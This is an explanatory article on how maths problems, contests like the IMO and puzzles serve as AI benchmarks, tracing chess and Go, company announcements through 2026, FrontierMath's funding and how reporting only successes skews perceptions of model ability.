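# Mathematics problems and puzzles as benchmarks for AI companies, and what they tell the public about machine intelligence

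## What these benchmarks are and where they came from

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of mathematics problems or puzzles. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic report scores on them when they release a model, and during 2026 they also announced answers to questions that no mathematician had settled. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The full headline of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) ends with the question "what does it mean?"

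Companies and newspapers treat a famous proof much like a test score, as a measure of how capable the machine is. A single conjecture is not strictly a benchmark, though, because nobody fixed a set of tasks beforehand.

### Four kinds of task

The simplest kind of task is a question whose answer the test's makers already know. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 8,500 word problems for a bright middle-school student. MATH, from the University of California, Berkeley, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. A program compares the model's final answer with the stored one, so grading takes almost no effort, but a faulty argument that reaches the right answer earns full credit. "Human level" on such a test is the score that some group of people got. On MATH, the average computer science PhD student scored about 40% and the best models at the time scored 5%, according to Skuse's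 *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. A panel of professional mathematicians would have set a different standard. Stored answers also carry the risk of contamination, which means that a problem's solution, or a very similar one, is in the model's training data.

Contests require full arguments. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world championship for school students, contestants get six problems and two sessions of four and a half hours. Human graders read each written proof and give it up to seven points. Hundreds of people sit the same paper, so AI scores can be compared with human ones, though all the contestants are teenagers, six to a country. Each medal covers a range of scores, so it doesn't show a contestant's exact rank. Google DeepMind (2025) put the share of contestants who win gold at about 8%. In 2025 it was nearer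 10%, and five contestants got every point, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025). The two AI systems with "gold-level" scores that year scored in the top tenth of the field, behind those five.

Abstract puzzles are designed to require little schooling or special knowledge, so the people whose scores are compared with the AI's are usually ordinary volunteers. In ARC-AGI, the best-known set, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A program then checks the result square by square. For a puzzle made of moves, such as the Tower of Hanoi, a program can replay the moves and check that each one is legal.

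An open problem is a mathematical question with no known published answer. Since there is no solution to compare a proof with, experts must read it or a computer must check it step by step, though a counterexample may need only a calculation. The most popular source is the Erdős problems, questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Skuse counted 1,217 of them in 2026, of which 692 were still open. First Proof is a similar set of ten lemmas (small auxiliary theorems) from the current research of eleven mathematicians, who had proved them but had not shown anyone the proofs.

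Open problems offer the weakest comparison with humans because people have no score on them. We know only that everyone who tried failed. Many of the best mathematicians of the past 167 years have tried to settle the Riemann hypothesis, while only a few people may have spent an afternoon on an obscure Erdős question.

### Chess and Go

Board games were used as benchmarks for machine intelligence before mathematics problems were. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, considered good chess a hallmark of human intellect, and in 1949 he hoped that a chess program would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems of greater significance". In 1989 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, said that a computer that could beat the champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, and that this was impossible. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) recounts what happened next.

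In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored each on up to 8,000 features of the board, most of which IBM's team had programmed by hand with advice from grandmasters.

IBM's main gain was publicity. Shenoy reports in *Kasparov Lost To Ibms Deep Blue Supercomputer* that the company spent about $5 million to stage the match, and that its experts used it to promote the machine for business work such as drug research. More than 300 journalists got accreditation for a press room that held 90, according to a University of Alberta account, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. IBM estimated over three billion "impressions", one for each time a person saw or heard of Deep Blue. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* also lists a boom in supercomputer sales and a rise in the share price worth billions among the gains,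 though in the stock market of 1997 it is hard to say how much of that was due to the match. IBM retired the machine after the match.

Newspaper columnists and specialists drew different lessons from the match. Charles Krauthammer titled a column in the *Weekly Standard* "Be Afraid" and saw it as a first glimpse of terrors to come. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said on television the next day that the result had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent in the way people are. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, allowed that Deep Blue was "a little bit intelligent".

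The sharpest criticism of computer chess came from John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". A Russian mathematician had once called chess the fruit fly of AI, meaning a simple case from which to learn general principles. McCarthy replied that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. In *AI as Sport* (1997), he imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play almost as well as before, because they split a position into parts and think about each. Programs like Deep Blue analyzed the position as a whole, so they could not have searched deeply enough on the wider board.

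Kasparov was wrong about what would come with a chess victory. Outside chess, Deep Blue could do nothing on his list, and a person had to move its pieces. IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, credits the computer's architecture with later uses in financial modelling and medicine, but that claim concerns its fast hardware rather than its ability to play chess. Machines that discuss books and write plays arrived some 25 years later, with language models.

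Go was the next target because it has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's kind of search. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. AlphaGo had learned from expert games and then from playing against itself. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) puts the audience at more than 200 million. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, traces the company's Olympiad systems back to that match, along with AlphaFold, the protein-structure program recognised with a share of a Nobel Prize. He has a stake in that account, but AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO together with a geometry program, does use the learning and search methods that DeepMind developed for games. In its blog post after the match, Google said the result boded well for other problems, but that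 a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was still a long way off.

Much of the public argument was about creativity, particularly AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, which commentators first took for a mistake. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the coverage and found that one expert in the *Washington Post* called the move creative, while another credited clever programming. A different article described AlphaGo's successor as "smart and self-aware". *Scientific American*'s *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* called the win a relatively narrow achievement, arguing that a specialised machine will sooner or later beat people at any task that can be defined precisely.

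*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) showed how narrow AlphaGo's skill was by considering variants of Go, such as a larger board, a doughnut-shaped board, or a rule that the first capture wins. A skilled human can adapt to these without starting again, but for many of them AlphaGo's engineers would have needed to reprogram and retrain it. AlphaGo had also learned from at least 100 million games, while Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

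DeepMind partly answered this objection in 2017 with AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Marcus (2018) replied in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that there was no evidence that the system transferred anything it learned from one game to another. So DeepMind had a training method that worked for several games, but no program that had improved at chess by studying Go.

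### Why mathematics took over

After Go, the companies moved to video games, and disputes over fairness got worse. DeepMind's StarCraft program won private matches while it could observe the whole map at once. It lost a live match after DeepMind made it move the camera as a human player must. Canaan and colleagues concluded that people and machines can't be compared completely fairly in a game. Mathematics tests don't involve cameras or reflexes, but testers must still decide such things as how long the machine may work and how many attempts it gets.

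Mathematics problems have answers that graders can check. Judging an essay requires taste, but a proof either holds or has a gap, and software can often determine which. Even people who could not follow an Olympiad problem know that it is hard. The contest's alumni add to its standing, since Maryam Mirzakhani and Terence Tao both won gold there before winning the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medals also let people compare machines with human contestants, as ratings did in chess, where a lead of 200 points means about three wins in four. "Gold at the Olympiad" is nearly as easy to put in a headline as a chess rating.

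Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, thinks the comparison with chess holds reasonably well for contests, which have a fixed syllabus, a guaranteed solution to every problem and a large archive of past contest papers to train on. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) explains that research has none of these. A research question may be impossible to answer with known methods, a trick that solved one problem often fails on the next, and a wrong lemma wastes all the work built on it. A model could therefore do very well at the IMO and still be a poor researcher.

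Companies may have moved to harder tests because models soon did so well on the easier ones. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K about two years after the test was released, and the best score on MATH rose from 5% in 2021 to 94.8% in 2024. Once every strong model scores near the top, a test no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, wrote FrontierMath to be much harder, with more than 350 problems that go up to early postdoctoral level. By the time Skuse wrote in 2026, a model had already scored 50%. It is difficult to invent very hard problems that have short, clean, known answers, and Epoch AI's next collection consisted of 15 questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer.

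### Models, harnesses and checked proofs

The systems that take these tests are mostly large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Early models answered immediately, which Skuse gives as the reason that OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was weak at algebra. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers, so that it can try an approach, find a mistake and go back.

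Up to a point, AI systems tend to give better answers when they spend more computing time on a problem, so the time spent is part of the result. In 2024, AlphaProof took three days in total to work on three Olympiad problems, after people had translated the questions into formal language. The 2025 systems read the questions in English and worked within the contest's time limit.

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and a budget. Liu describes one called Rethlas, developed by a group he belongs to. One agent writes a proof, and a second checks it without seeing the reasoning that led to it. They repeat this until the second agent finds no errors or gaps. On a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro on its own gave a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas gave a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu chose this example to present his group's work, so it is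 evidence that a harness can make the difference, but not of how often it does. Readers therefore have reason to ask what other software was running when an announcement names only a model.

Many of the announcements of 2026 also came with a proof in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The author writes every definition, statement and step in a formal language, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from what came before. People can therefore trust proofs that nobody could read. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up more than 250,000 pages.

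The kernel does not check whether the theorem in the file is the intended one. Suppose an author means to prove something about even numbers but mistakenly writes "every even number that is also odd". No such number exists, so any claim about all such numbers is true, and Lean will correctly accept the proof. Somebody who knows the subject has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Yates (2026) made this point in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the Riemann announcement.

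The comparison takes far less work than reading the proof, because it covers only the statement and the definitions it relies on. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which work on Lean and its library of formal mathematics, endorsed the Riemann proof the next day. But when OpenAI released a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with about 230,000 lines of Lean in September 2026, critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

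### From the 2025 Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

The dates and results below follow Liu's history.

- July 2025: Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solve five of the six IMO problems.
- January 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produces proofs of several Erdős problems, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, puts them into Lean.
- February 2026: Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solves four open Erdős problems in a study of 700.
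- February 2026: On First Proof's ten lemmas, experts accept about five solutions from OpenAI and six from Aletheia.
- May 2026: An internal OpenAI model disproves Erdős's conjecture on how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.
- July 2026: Alpöge, with Claude Fable 5, finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial maps, in three or more dimensions.
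- 1 August 2026: OpenAI releases results on ten open problems from its model Astra, all with Lean proofs.
- 12 August 2026: Alpöge and two co-authors, with Claude, announce the twelve missing Hadamard matrices (grids of 1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows) of order below 2,000.
- 23 August 2026: Alpöge and Claude answer Heinz Hopf's question of 1947 about whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure.
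- September 2026: OpenAI releases its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations with an added force can break down in finite time.
- October 2026: OpenAI publishes 722 manuscripts, the product of about 4,000 attempted problems.
- 20 November 2026: Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge post an AI-assisted proof of the same breakdown without the added force, the version that carries a million-dollar prize.
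- 20 November 2026: Alpöge announces the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

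## How a problem becomes a company announcement

The companies themselves announced most of the results in that list. A company has usually chosen the problem, run the model and arranged the grading before outsiders hear of a result. The 2025 IMO is a good example because OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models both scored 35 out of 42, but the companies handled the grading and the announcement differently.

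### Choosing the problem

Three researchers, Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, started OpenAI's attempt only a few months before the IMO. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei called it "a mad dash", and Hsu said the contest was an inspiring target because it was well known among AI researchers. Wei's scientific reason for the attempt was that people can usually agree on whether a proof is correct.

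A company that enters the IMO can't pick the questions. The organisers set six new ones each year and keep them secret until the exam, so outsiders can be fairly sure that the answers were not in the training data. A company does choose which open problems to try, and it helps if a newspaper can explain the question. When OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about equal distances in May 2026, The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) could state the problem in a sentence and add that Erdős had offered $300 for an answer and raised the prize to $500 in 1995. Although anyone can look up how famous such a problem is, outsiders can't see which other problems the company tried unless it tells them.

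### Running the model

Both companies used experimental models that the public could not try. OpenAI said that its model kept to the students' time limits and had no internet access or software tools, but outsiders could not verify this.

Google DeepMind described its preparation in more detail. Its system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, explored several lines of argument in parallel before settling on an answer. The company had trained it further on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and put general hints about IMO problems into its instructions. OpenAI presented its model as less specialised. Its researcher Jerry Tworek said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Brown said the team had also collected and curated high-quality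 mathematical data for training. Both statements can be true, but they leave unclear how much of the preparation was specific to mathematics.

Terence Tao explained why such details matter by imagining an exam in which the team leader gives the six students several days, lets them work together, suggests promising approaches, and hands in only the best of their six answers. Students who might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could then reliably win gold. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, raised the same problem in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, noting that models often write many solutions, grade them and submit the one they rate highest, which no student can do. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they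 used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

These objections weaken the comparison with students more than they weaken the result. A program that tries a hundred approaches at once and submits one correct proof has still produced a correct proof. But calling the result a "gold medal" compares the machine with people, and the missing details matter for that comparison.

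### Grading

Three former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's proofs independently, and each score became final once all three agreed. The IMO's own graders marked Google's. In Google's announcement, Dolinar confirmed the score of 35. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* quoted him as saying the graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

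Official marking involves more than an expert reading the proof. Coordinators use a confidential marking scheme, hear from team leaders and discuss cases with one another to keep marks consistent. In a discussion on the Lean community's online chat three weeks before the results (Myers and Buzzard, 2025), Joseph Myers assumed that an AI's score would be comparable with a student's only if graders used the same schemes. He thought developers who wanted an independent assessment should have approached the organisers some time earlier.

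*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking for marks on the spot. The coordinator did not name the companies, but warned readers to be sceptical of any claim that coordinators had "verified" a result, since no formal agreement governed how AI systems took part. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) had written rules for AI entrants by 2026. Its *Rules & Format* covers who may take part, how the organisers evaluate the models and how they publish the results.

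The choice of graders probably made little difference to the 2025 scores. A marking scheme matters most for partial credit, and each company's model got full marks on five problems and nothing on the sixth. Both companies also posted the proofs online. One reader in the discussion of the coordinator's account went through three of the five and expected full marks for both companies, though OpenAI's proofs were wordy and oddly phrased. So outsiders could check the scores quite well, though not how the models had produced the proofs.

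### Timing

The IMO's board asked the AI companies that had worked with it to wait until 28 July to announce their results, according to Harmonic, one of those companies. The board wanted the students to be recognized first. OpenAI had not arranged its grading with the IMO, and Wei announced its result on X on Saturday 19 July, shortly after the closing ceremony.

Brown defended the timing, saying that a board member he spoke to had asked OpenAI to wait until after the ceremony and that it had done so. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited the company to take part in a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said that nobody had offered it a version in ordinary language. Critics replied that OpenAI would have learned of the later date if it had asked to cooperate. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI apparently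 honored the one request it received and didn't hear about the later date because it had stayed out of the talks.

Google DeepMind announced its result on Monday 21 July. Demis Hassabis wrote that the company had not announced it on Friday out of respect for the board's original request, and that it now had permission to publish. Willison had repeated a rumour that Google's press office caused the delay, and corrected it in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). He also observed that OpenAI had beaten Google to the publicity. Harmonic waited for the agreed date, nine days after the news broke, to announce that its system had also solved five problems, with proofs in Lean.

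The Decoder read OpenAI's quick announcement as a direct response to MathArena, a project that runs public models on new contest papers and had just published poor results on the same six problems. That is possible, but the only evidence for it is the order of events. OpenAI would have had reason enough to hurry anyway, because the contest ended that day and a rival had a result ready.

### Press coverage

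Journalists and editors choose the words at this step, but the companies supply much of the material. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that the result "may end up looking like a 'moon-landing moment' for AI". In Riehl's article a few weeks later, the qualifier "may end up" was missing from the statement that researchers like Bubeck had celebrated the models' successes as a "moon landing moment".

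Editors gave the same 35-point score different headlines. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) treated the story as a race between companies, and noted that only Google had officially entered. Popular Science wrote that human teenagers had beaten AI, since five students had perfect scores. South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold* presented the result as a victory for AI. All three headlines were accurate, but each would have given readers a different idea of who had won.

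The South China Morning Post also carried a forecast from Junehyuk Jung, a professor at Brown University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, who thought the result suggested that mathematicians were less than a year away from using AI to solve open research problems. Jung's tie to the company was a reason for caution, but the forecast was right, since AI systems were solving open Erdős problems by January 2026. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the gold medal immensely impressive but said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Sixteen months later, in November 2026, Alpöge announced the proof made with Claude.

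### The same problems on public models

People who opened a chatbot in July 2025 to try the "gold-medal" AI got a much weaker model. MathArena gave the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) to models that were already available, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Gemini scored highest, with 13 points out of 42, short of the 19 needed for bronze. The graders found logical errors, incomplete arguments and invented theorems. *MathArena* (2025), the project's paper, lists scores below 40% for all the models on the 2025 IMO.

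For each answer, MathArena had the model write 32 solutions and judge them against one another in a knockout tournament, then submitted only the winner. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that this raised the scores significantly. So the gap between 13 and 35 was not only because the companies allowed their own models more attempts.

The difference in underlying ability may have been smaller than the difference in points. In the best of four trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the third problem and earned much of the credit on two others. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that the same public model could solve all five problems inside a purpose-built harness. They had helped it by suggesting a proof by induction for the first problem and coordinates for the second. Epoch AI noted that nobody had independently verified this result, but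 thought it supported the same conclusion as the other evidence.

Epoch AI also argued that the 2025 IMO paper happened to be a poor test of progress. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of IMO problems on a scale on which 25 is medium, 40 is hard and 50 is "brutal". He rated the five problems that the models solved at 25 or below, and the sixth at 50. The paper had no problems in between, which might have revealed a new ability. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before.

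The models' proofs also tended to follow the obvious route. In the first problem, a person can see from a picture that removing one line along the side of a triangle leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the models used paragraphs of algebra to prove it. Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability, because each company's model submitted one answer per problem and made no logical slip in any of the five. That achievement is useful but smaller than the headlines suggested.

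### The 2026 Olympiad

A year later, two companies said their AI systems had scored 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai. Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company that runs the social network RedNote, reported the score for its model dots-note-3.0, and Huawei reported it for its system Celia. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

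The procedure for AI entrants was clearer than in 2025. Xiaohongshu said that companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, had to submit solutions within a set time, and could not intervene while the model worked. The organisers then graded the solutions. Outsiders still relied on the companies for this description and for the scores, which the companies announced within days of the closing ceremony.

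The announcement was also a product launch. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that Dots-note-3.0 was a test version and the lightest of three related models, and that the company promised to release it openly "in the near future". OpenAI and Google had also mentioned their products in 2025. Wei said that GPT-5 was coming soon, though without the new ability, and Google promised a version of its Deep Think model to testers and then to subscribers of its most expensive plan.

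This time the public models were not far behind the companies' entries. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom, and said that all four got the full 42 points. Das had an interest in the results, because Menlo had invested in both Anthropic and Axiom. Cline, which sells a coding agent, got more varied results in its own test. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 42, for about $3, and Claude Fable 5's was 41. Moonshot's Kimi K3, to which Das had given full marks, got 35.

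The seven-point difference for Kimi K3 shows how much a score can depend on who runs and marks the test, even when the model and problems are the same. In its title, Cline also gives DeepSeek a gold medal for 30 points, though gold required 35 in 2025. The medal boundaries change each year with the students' results, so medals from different years aren't the same achievement.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

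Anybody can read an IMO paper after the exam, but FrontierMath, a harder benchmark from Epoch AI, works only if its problems stay private. Outsiders therefore need to know who has seen the problems, and for several weeks they didn't know.

Epoch AI published the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25% on it. Earlier models had scored about 2%. The same day, Epoch AI posted a revised version of its paper, which acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time. In January 2025 Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six of them had told her they were unaware of it.

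Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, a promise outsiders had no way to check.

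To address this, Epoch AI set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When it later wrote a harder tier of 50 problems, also with OpenAI's money, it held back 20 of them. A model that had memorized the other problems would do noticeably worse on the ones that OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI also began stating on the benchmark's web page what OpenAI owned and could see.

When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, well below the 25% that OpenAI had announced the previous December. The public model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI had probably given its own version more computing time, and the set of problems had changed in between, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise. Still, customers in April could not reproduce the score that had made the news.

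The harder tier also brought publicity. Scientific American described a 2025 meeting where mathematicians tried to write questions that OpenAI's o4-mini could not answer. They eventually found ten. Ken Ono, a participant, said of the model's reasoning, "That's what a scientist does. That's frightening." The article's vivid testimony from independent experts came out of an effort to build a test that OpenAI was paying for.

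### Recruitment and fundraising

Ono left the University of Virginia later that year to join Axiom, the start-up that Carina Hong had founded after raising concerns about FrontierMath. Other start-ups have also hired well-known mathematicians. A company without a product can show investors little besides these people and their results.

According to *Axiom Math*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, Axiom raised $64 million in its first funding round in October 2025. On 6 December its system AxiomProver attempted the Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for North American undergraduates, and in January the company released the proofs. In February 2026 Axiom, which had no revenue, raised more than $100 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures that valued it at $1.5 billion, about five times its October valuation.

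An announcement's title can leave a different impression from its text. According to the subtitle of Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), AxiomProver "Solves All Problems at Putnam 2025". Axiom plainly discloses in the text that the system solved eight of the twelve problems within the exam time and the other four afterwards. A student would get no marks for problems solved after the exam. Anyone can check AxiomProver's proofs because they are in Lean.

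In the same weeks, Axiom made headlines with answers to research-level questions, one of which turned out to misrepresent the result of a literature search. Its later evidence was stronger. In May 2026 the company told Axios that five leading journals had accepted articles written by people and containing proofs from AxiomProver. Axios published the news as an exclusive, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Axiom chose the outlet and the timing, but not the journals' referees, who had no stake in the company.

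Harmonic followed a similar path. It presented its 2025 IMO result in a live broadcast about "mathematical superintelligence" with its executive chairman, Vlad Tenev, who also runs the trading company Robinhood. In November 2025 it announced that it had raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. For both companies, the order of events is consistent with the results having attracted the money, but doesn't prove it. Investors were putting large sums into AI start-ups of every kind at the time, and Axiom raised its first $64 million before it had a contest result.

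### Advertisement or research

Daniel Spielman, a mathematician at Yale University, objected that nearly all the papers on what language models could do in mathematics came from people at the companies that made the models. "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement," he said in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. Partly in response, he helped to organise First Proof, the test on unpublished lemmas.

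The laboratories say that mathematics is a means to something else. Hsu said that everything OpenAI's team did for the IMO also had to be useful for building more general AI, and that winning competitions was not the goal. Wei pointed to the length of the tasks. A strong mathematician needs a second or two for a primary-school problem, about ten minutes for a question in the American qualifying contest, and about ninety minutes for an IMO problem, so the sequence measures how long a model can reason correctly. Hsu thought that a model that learned to write and judge whole proofs would be better prepared for ordinary work, where an answer may be mostly right but contain a few errors.

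Some evidence supports this account. Tworek said that the IMO model came from the same training system as OpenAI's general-purpose agent and its entry in a programming contest. The mathematical ability, at least, did reach customers. A year later they could get a perfect IMO score for about $3, whereas IBM never sold a champion-level chess computer.

But the laboratories' argument does not really answer Spielman's, because a problem that is hard, famous and easy to check is both a good research target and a good advertisement. It matters to outsiders how much of an announcement they can check for themselves, and some companies have improved on this. When OpenAI released its ten results in August 2026, it put a Lean proof of each on a public website, so nobody had to trust graders it had chosen. It also said the computing for all ten cost about $2,000, according to noze's *Ten mathematical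 results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Readers can check the proofs with Lean, but they have to take OpenAI's word for the cost.

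## Successes reported without the failures

The Lean files for OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 don't list the problems the model failed to solve. Without knowing how many there were, nobody can work out how often the model succeeds, and people who hear only about the solved problems will expect too much of it on the next one. This distortion is a selection effect, which occurs when the outcome of a case affects whether we see it. Reporting bias is the kind of selection effect that occurs when people announce successes but not failures.

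### What the announcements leave out

Tao (2026) wrote on the social network Mastodon in January that reporting bias was one of the biggest obstacles to judging how often AI tools succeed. A person or company whose tool makes no progress on an open problem has little reason to say so, and a reported failure is less likely to go viral than a success. So even if every company published its failures, people who follow AI through social media would still hear mostly about successes.

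The post praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for their website, which records both the successes and the failures of language models on open problems. Tao concluded that the true success rate on Erdős problems was then only one or two per cent. With more than 600 problems open, that still meant about six to twelve solutions, enough for a steady run of headlines. Nearly all the solved problems were among the easiest, and the typical Erdős problem was still too hard for the models.

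Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, complains that most of the evidence about AI and mathematics does not come from controlled conditions. It names several things that often go undisclosed. Together with the failures themselves, they make a list of five:

- the problems that the system tried and did not solve
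- the number of attempts, since a proof on the first try is better evidence of skill than one on the thousandth
- the computing cost, for failed attempts as well as successful ones
- the human guidance, which may be as slight as choosing the problem or as great as supplying the main idea
- the overlap with earlier literature, because a model may be adapting an argument that somebody has already published

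*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, calls for a record of the whole process, including the versions of the model and tools, the resources used, and each point at which a person stepped in. It also distinguishes three meanings of reproducing a result: checking the Lean file again, running the process again, and working out the argument independently. Outsiders could recheck the Lean files for OpenAI's ten proofs, but they could not rerun the process because OpenAI had used an unreleased version of its model Astra.

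### The arithmetic of many problems

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of solving each of *n* problems, and success on one has no effect on the others. The expected number of solved problems is *np*. The chance that the system fails on all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that it solves at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Two hypothetical companies announce only their successes. The first company's system has a 1% chance of solving each problem and tries 2,000 problems, which yields about 20 announcements. The second company's system has a 5% chance and tries 100 problems, which yields about five. The public sees about four times as many results from the first company, although the second company's system is five times as likely to solve any given problem.

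Both companies are also almost certain to have a success to announce. The chance of solving no problems is about two in a billion for the first company and 0.6% for the second. Even a system with a 1% chance of solving each problem has a 63% chance of solving at least one out of 100. A single solved problem is therefore weak evidence about the success rate unless we know how many others the company tried.

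Real problems vary in difficulty, and solving one may help with another. The expected number of successes is still *np* if *p* is the average chance of success across the problems. The formula for the chance of at least one success is less robust because it relies on the results being independent.

### Repeated attempts at one problem

The same formula applies to repeated attempts at a single problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@k. A company can truthfully write "our model solved the problem" whether the model needed one attempt or 500.

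The assumption of independence is optimistic, because attempts by the same model tend to resemble one another. A model that lacks the idea a problem requires may lack it on every attempt. Extra attempts help most on problems that the model can already nearly solve.

Somebody must then pick out the correct attempt. Lean can do this with little effort if the formal statement is right. Otherwise, the model or a person has to choose the proof that looks best, and some wrong proofs look very good. The first company has about 1,980 failures. Suppose that 1% of them produce a wrong proof that gets past the reviewers. The company would then announce about 20 wrong proofs, half of its 40 announcements. The second company has only 95 failures and, with equally careful reviewers, would announce about one wrong proof alongside its five correct ones.

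Trying thousands of problems, many times each, is a sensible way to find new theorems. But the number of problems and attempts matters when people use the results to judge how capable the system is.

### Thirteen results from 700 problems

Google DeepMind did publish how many Erdős problems it attempted in its early 2026 study. The company screened 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open and reported results on 13. That is 1.9%, which agrees with Tao's estimate from January.

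The 1.9% figure overstates how often the system proves open conjectures, because somebody had already solved some of the 13 problems and the system found the answers in the literature. Jiang and colleagues note that the study separates these from other progress. The rate would be 0.6% if it counted only the four open problems that the company's agent Aletheia solved.

The denominator of 700 is also inexact. The website lists a problem as open if Bloom did not know of a solution, so some of the 700 were not actually open, and the study may have missed published solutions to others. In a screening, people examine only the answers that pass an earlier filter, so a correct proof that the filter rejects counts as a failure. These errors bias the success rate in different directions, and 0.6% is only a rough figure. Outsiders can still debate it because Google DeepMind reported the failures.

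### The ten advances of August

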